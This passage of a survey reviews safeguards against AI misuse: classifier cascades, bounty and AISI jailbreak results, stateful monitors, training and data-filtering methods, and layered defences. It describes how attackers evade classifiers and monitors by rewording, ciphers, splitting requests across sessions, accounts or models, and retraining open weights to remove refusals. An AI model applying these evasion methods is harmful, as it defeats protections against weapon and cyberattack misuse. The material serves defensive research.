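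On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as the larger separate classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. The probe and the classifier had less overlap in their mistakes than two separate classifiers did, so one often caught what the other missed. The probe had a higher false-alarm rate on harmless scientific questions.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier. The system then combines both scores:

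final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives a score of 3 (95%) and the classifier gives −5 (less than 1%), the final score is −0.6 (about 35%). The second stage can therefore override the probe when the probe scores an ordinary biology question too high.

### How much the system improved

The table shows the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Compute is relative to the older system, and the last column is the share of real traffic each system refused.

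| System | Guarded model | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

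The clearest result is that the final system needs about one-fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier, which makes it practical to check every conversation.

In a like-for-like comparison, the final system reduced false alarms by about a third, from 0.073% for a rebuilt version of the older system to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger drop in their headline comparison, which uses the 0.38% rate from 2025. That rate came from a different classifier, a different set of rules and only 5,000 conversations. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

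The evidence on security is harder to interpret because the counts are so low. If the exchange classifier and the older system were equally vulnerable, and each query had the same independent chance of success, a split at least as favourable as two against 13 would occur about a quarter of the time. Combining the three newer systems gives firmer evidence. They had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate, and chance would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time.

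Even if the difference is real, it might not come from reading the prompt and answer together. The exchange classifier also used a larger model than the older output classifier did. A larger classifier that read only the answer might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the researchers do not report testing one.

The systems also protected different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier tests showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. If anything, the newer classifiers may have had a harder task, since a more capable model can understand requests disguised in more complicated ways. For the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum bounty to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The larger bounty and the samples should have helped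 the attackers, but the new questions could have made the task easier or harder.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final test. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and nobody got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The paper describes this as finding no universal jailbreak. But it also defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on a majority of the target questions, and the high-risk vulnerability yielded answers to at least six of the eight.

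The absence of a complete success is also only limited evidence of improvement. In the older system, participants found four attacks that got it to answer every question, or about one per 174,000 queries. At that rate, a test of 198,000 queries would find no such attack about one time in three.

Results also depend on who does the testing. In the bounty program, no attack on the two-stage cascade got it to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that system, with "substantial effort and automated tools". They don't report a comparable expert test of the final version, so the thousands of hours bounty hunters spent don't show how long a skilled team would need to find a universal jailbreak.

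### Tests of newer models in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs such teams and tests models from several companies. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's summary of AISI's first public report on trends in AI. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

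Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Across models, general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort a company puts into its defences. A company that protects its model well against biological misuse may therefore leave other subjects almost unprotected.

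Those times are still short for someone planning a weapon over months. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report, described how Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. Automation may further reduce the human effort. In February, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

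OpenAI trains its models to refuse, runs separate safety classifiers, and looks for misuse afterwards. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does, to detect cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and also resisted jailbreaks better over longer tasks. It attributes the higher refusal rate to new ways of training the model itself, so the result does not measure the classifiers.

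The biosecurity group SecureBio had a rare chance to test a model with and without its classifiers. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group asked versions of OpenAI's latest flagship model for help evading biological screening. An early version rarely refused with the classifiers off, while every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout the tests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

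The classifiers compensated for a failure in the model's training. They also hid that failure, because someone testing only the finished product would have recorded a perfect result for both versions. The benchmark does not show whether a persistent attacker could have got past the classifiers, which for a time were the main protection against such requests.

Anthropic has changed what happens after a classifier flags something. When a cybersecurity request to Fable 5 is flagged, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it instead. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. A false alarm is less disruptive when the user gets a weaker answer instead of none, so the company can tolerate more of them. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. That could be far more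 often than the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate, though a session contains many exchanges and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects.

A jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on the model, which interrupted the launch. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back around 1 July with a new classifier that blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The figure shows that a developer can close a known gap quickly, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported yet.

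Around the same time, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not stop. Such a scale could help resolve disputes like the one over the hacker's claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that testing found no jailbreak of critical severity. This is a weaker result than finding no jailbreaks, and it depends on the scale's threshold for "critical."

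Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic can therefore keep a broad filter on the public version and still give the model to some researchers whose work the filter would block.

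### Rewording, chunking and encoding compared

Trained classifiers outperform text matching most when an attacker rewords the content. Renaming variables was enough to get a famous function past Copilot's filter. Anthropic trained its classifiers on paraphrases and translations, and the 2025 version blocked most attacks even when they used changes missing from its training data.

Rewording is a different problem for a classifier than for a copy filter. A question about a toxin may stop being dangerous if someone rewrites it as a general question about proteins, whereas a function is still a copy after someone renames its variables. Rewording was one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports against the 2025 prototype. The other was to get very long answers, which scored points with the automatic grader because of their length.

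Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. On a sample of the prompts from that test, even a model without safeguards gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time, probably because participants had altered the questions so much. Some of the answers the classifiers seemed to miss may therefore have been ordinary science, but only an expert could tell.

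Whether a classifier catches content split into chunks depends on where the pieces are. An exchange classifier can detect fragments within one conversation when the model reassembles them. Copilot's filter similarly checks a suggestion together with nearby code, but it covers only about 150 characters. A classifier also has no fixed minimum length, so an attacker cannot calculate in advance how small each piece must be.

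If a user asks for the pieces in separate conversations, a classifier that judges one conversation at a time is no more likely to catch them than a text filter. In tests by Glukhov and colleagues, harmless-looking questions rarely set off the safety classifier. A text filter could use a record of earlier conversations more easily than a classifier could, because it would only need to join the pieces of a novel and match them to the original. Joined answers about chemistry may look like a student's coursework, so a classifier would have to infer what the user intends to do with them.

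Classifiers have a partial advantage over text filters when text is encoded. A text filter can decode only the encodings its designer anticipated, while a classifier can learn to recognise encoded text and block it without decoding it. An exchange classifier also has access to any encoding rule that the user states in the prompt.

The classifier may still be unable to apply the rule. To keep costs down, developers use classifiers that are smaller than the models they guard, and a large model may be able to follow a cipher that a small one can't. This would explain why some complex ciphers often got past Anthropic's exchange classifier in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. A probe could reduce this gap because it reads the guarded model's activations, and that model has to work out what an encoded request means in order to answer it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe caught some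 attacks that separate classifiers missed, but they did not report how well it worked on ciphers.

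## Protections beyond the single output

Sometimes no single answer contains enough evidence to justify blocking it, such as when a user requests harmless-looking parts separately. A provider can instead judge requests together, restrict accounts, or change the model so that less can be extracted from it.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker can gain by splitting a harmful question into separate requests. They used a language model to write 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models got wrong and safety-trained models refused. A weak model then broke each question into parts, asked a stronger model about the parts and combined the replies. When asked directly, GPT-5 scored only 1.3%, mostly because it refused to answer. Splitting the questions raised this to 45.3%, while the best ordinary jailbreak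 reached 18.7%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the gain in knowledge was smaller than the rise from 1.3% suggests.

### Reading the whole conversation

A stateful monitor keeps track of earlier requests and outputs and assesses them together. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight version that follows a conversation as it develops. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested such monitors on simulated conversations with AI agents. In the harmful conversations, the user split a task into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests. After each message, the monitor reread the conversation and rated how suspicious it was on a scale from 1 to 10.

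The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. At that limit, the sequential monitor flagged 95.6% of the harmful ones, compared with 78.4% for a monitor that read only the agent's latest message. But a service with a million harmless conversations a day could then get 100,000 false alarms daily.

The sequential monitor also flagged many conversations too early. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. This happened in only 16.6% of harmful conversations, compared with 43.3% for a version that read the same text but judged only the agent's actions. With most of the models tested, even monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

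Judging actions helped more when the harmful instruction came from a compromised tool, such as an email that the agent read. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. The original sequential monitor scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, and the version that judged actions scored 0.985. One language model wrote all the agents' replies in these tests, and no attacker adapted to the monitors, so real attackers may be harder to catch.

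### Remembering a user's history

If a monitor tracks only one conversation, a user can evade it by starting another. Brown and colleagues therefore tested monitors that keep a history for each account. A monitor that keeps only the latest requests is easy to defeat, because the user can add harmless requests until the harmful ones drop out of the history. The researchers instead kept the 30 requests that a classifier had rated most suspicious, however old they were, and had a second model judge them together.

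This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger of two judge models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the smaller one. When one request in a hundred was harmful and the monitor had to catch 90% of the harmful cases, 87% of its flags were still wrong, compared with 98.5% without the history. The paper labels these figures false-positive rates, but they always equal the share of flags that were wrong. A provider that banned users based on these flags alone would mostly ban innocent people.

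*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the requests looked. Experts first list the components of each attack, such as a login form that collects passwords and a deceptive email. After each session, a language model checks the outputs against these lists and ticks any component that the user now has. Ticks accumulate across sessions, and harmless sessions don't remove them. The system flags the user once the ticks cover a set fraction of any one attack's components.

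On 336 test cases, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. About 95% of each detector's flags were correct, but the test set was balanced between attacks and harmless use. That share would be much smaller in real traffic, where attacks are rare. Ticks that never expire could also cause false alarms, since over the years a web developer may both build login forms and write code to send email. Like a copy filter limited to its index, Magnet can detect only the attacks that someone has added to its list.

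### Linking accounts

An attacker can avoid a per-user history by spreading requests over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares requests from all accounts:

1. An ordinary monitor rates each new request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request and its context into an embedding and assigns it to a cluster of similar requests, whichever accounts they came from.
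3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests.
4. If the new request looks suspicious enough, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

The system compares each request with a summary of each cluster, not with every earlier request, so it added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The researchers tested the stateful monitor and an ordinary one on simulated cyberattacks in which one model divided the work among agents in separate accounts. They mixed in 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. When both monitors refused 1.47% of harmless conversations, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%. To catch 85% of attacks, the stateful monitor had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations and the ordinary one 9.0%.

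That is an improvement, but a 1.47% refusal rate still means about 400 refusals in 27,200 harmless conversations. The rate is roughly 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final classifier system refused.

Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to the scores and clusters. They found that changing vocabulary or file names could scatter one attack across several clusters, much as renaming variables had hidden the Quake function from Copilot's filter, so the researchers had the monitor check several related clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers kept trying variants of the same prompt under different accounts. Brown and colleagues accept that someone who disguises the parts well enough can still get past it.

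### Other providers and privacy

Linking accounts works only within one company. In the 2025 tests by Brown and colleagues, the attacker used a separate weak model to divide each question and combine the replies, so the provider of the stronger model received only the parts. Isak and Dressman point out that an attacker could also send each part to whichever model was least likely to recognise it as harmful. To detect this, competing companies would have to share their users' requests or records derived from them.

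Stateful monitoring also requires a provider to keep more information about everyone. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to replace than a username. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A checklist reveals less than a full transcript, but a mistaken record that someone has collected parts of a weapon could seriously harm that person if it leaked. Deleting records sooner protects users, but it also lets an attacker wait until earlier records are deleted before making the next request.

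### Training a model to paraphrase

A developer can also train a model to copy less. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer a paraphrase to the text they had memorised. They gave a model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages whose next 32 tokens it reproduced most closely. They then had another model paraphrase these passages, and trained the original model on each passage paired with its paraphrase.

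For a memorised passage x and its paraphrase y, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β log [π(x) / π₀(x)])

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a text during training, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, β is a scaling factor, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the paraphrase gains probability relative to the memorised passage.

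The share of book passages that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 closely reproduced fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, although the training had not used those passages. For web passages, the share fell from 33.4% to 21.6%. Chen and colleagues also tried two unlearning methods on the book collection. These almost eliminated copying from the books but had little effect on copying in stories, poems and speeches.

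ParaPO also suppressed copying that users want. The model's success at quoting public-domain books and poems fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. The researchers then trained another model, Tulu 3, to respond to a switch in its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Set to "Copying: Yes", the model quoted almost as well as before (27.5%, down from 28.0%). Set to "Copying: No", its close copying of web passages fell from 19.9% to 7.6%.

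The switch works because the memorised text is still in the weights. ParaPO therefore reduces accidental copying but does not remove the text that a determined user might extract. Chen and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion weights, and they did not try to reduce copying of plots or characters. The method would not help with weapons instructions, because a paraphrase would be just as useful as the original.

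### Cleaning the training data

Removing text before training can prevent a model from memorising it. Deleting exact duplicates helps considerably, but slightly altered copies also contribute to memorisation. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates, each altered copy contributes about 0.8 times as much as an exact one.

Near-duplicates are common in training data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined passages that occur 32 times in the Pile and found that a tenth of them had more than 32 additional near-duplicates. A developer who searches only for exact duplicates would leave these near-duplicates in the data, just as an exact-match filter lets reworded copies through.

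Deduplication doesn't remove dangerous knowledge, because many documents can explain the same fact in different words. A developer has to filter by subject instead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted all of these, 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, a classifier restored harmless documents during the final stage.

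Filtering the training data used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Models trained on the filtered data scored at about chance on questions related to biological threats when they had to rate each answer separately. These questions tested harmless related knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

Deleting whole documents also discards useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did so badly on medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computing to match the result.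 The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Data filtering keeps knowledge out of the model for every user, so unlike an output filter, it can't let a doctor's question through while blocking someone else's. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) offers a possible solution called GRAM, which places selected knowledge in separate modules that a developer can remove. One training run then produces several versions of the model, and a provider could give the fuller version only to approved users.

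### When anyone can download the model

If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers without the developer's output filter. The developer doesn't receive their requests, so it cannot monitor them or ban users, and it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

Users can also retrain the model. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that a small amount of training can remove refusals because the underlying abilities remain in the weights. None of the methods the researchers tested could delete an ability from a finished model in a way that resisted tampering and left useful skills intact. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that a few hundred steps of retraining can restore abilities that developers tried to remove after training.

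Filtering the original training data gives longer-lasting protection. The models built by O'Brien and colleagues still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also trained models against medical text while they were learning from filtered data. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. These methods make an ability harder to restore, but not impossible, since an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model.

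Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone gives them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models performed well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made them much worse at using the passage. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

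### Bans, limits and repairs

A company that hosts its own model can act against accounts as well as outputs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic also banned the accounts involved.

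A human reviewer can study such patterns more carefully than a monitor that must decide within seconds. But if the review comes later, banning the user cannot recover stolen data or take back an answer the user has already read. Fixing a weakness quickly also does not prevent the first successful attack. Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier, for example, now blocks a jailbreak that had already worked.

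The earlier formula for false alarms also gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.001, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. A limit of 50 attempts a day would spread 1,000 attempts over 20 days, which would give reviewers more time to notice them but would not otherwise reduce the risk.

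Suppose each failed attempt also carries a 10% chance that the provider bans the account. An account then lasts about ten attempts and has about a 1% chance of producing a success. The attacker still needs about 1,000 attempts for a 63% chance of at least one success, but also needs about 100 accounts.

How much this helps depends on how hard it is to get a new account. An attacker can easily replace accounts that are free and need only an email address. Brown and colleagues (2025) suggest stronger identity or payment checks, and point out that frequent switching between accounts may look suspicious. Stronger checks also burden honest users, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous.

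### Why misses may not multiply

Developers often combine several protections so that one can catch what another misses. If three protections each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 2% of attacks use a disguise that defeats every layer. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 8.2% of the other attacks. If those misses are independent, the chance of getting past all three layers is:

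0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

That is about 2.05%, roughly 20 times the first estimate, even though each layer is as accurate as before. The table shows how the difference grows if an attacker chooses attacks at random.

| Attempts | Success if misses are independent | Success with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 19% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 87% |

A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower an attacker's chance of getting through on each attempt only from 2.05% to 2.00%. An attacker who discovered the disguise could use it instead of choosing at random, and get through every time.

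Layers that depend on the same information are likely to share weaknesses. The two stateful monitors by Brown and colleagues both select evidence using suspicion scores for single requests, so a request that the first classifier scores as harmless may never reach the later model. Anthropic reduces this problem by pairing a probe with a separate classifier. Identity checks and rate limits differ even more from a classifier because they don't depend on the text, so a paraphrase or cipher can't evade them.
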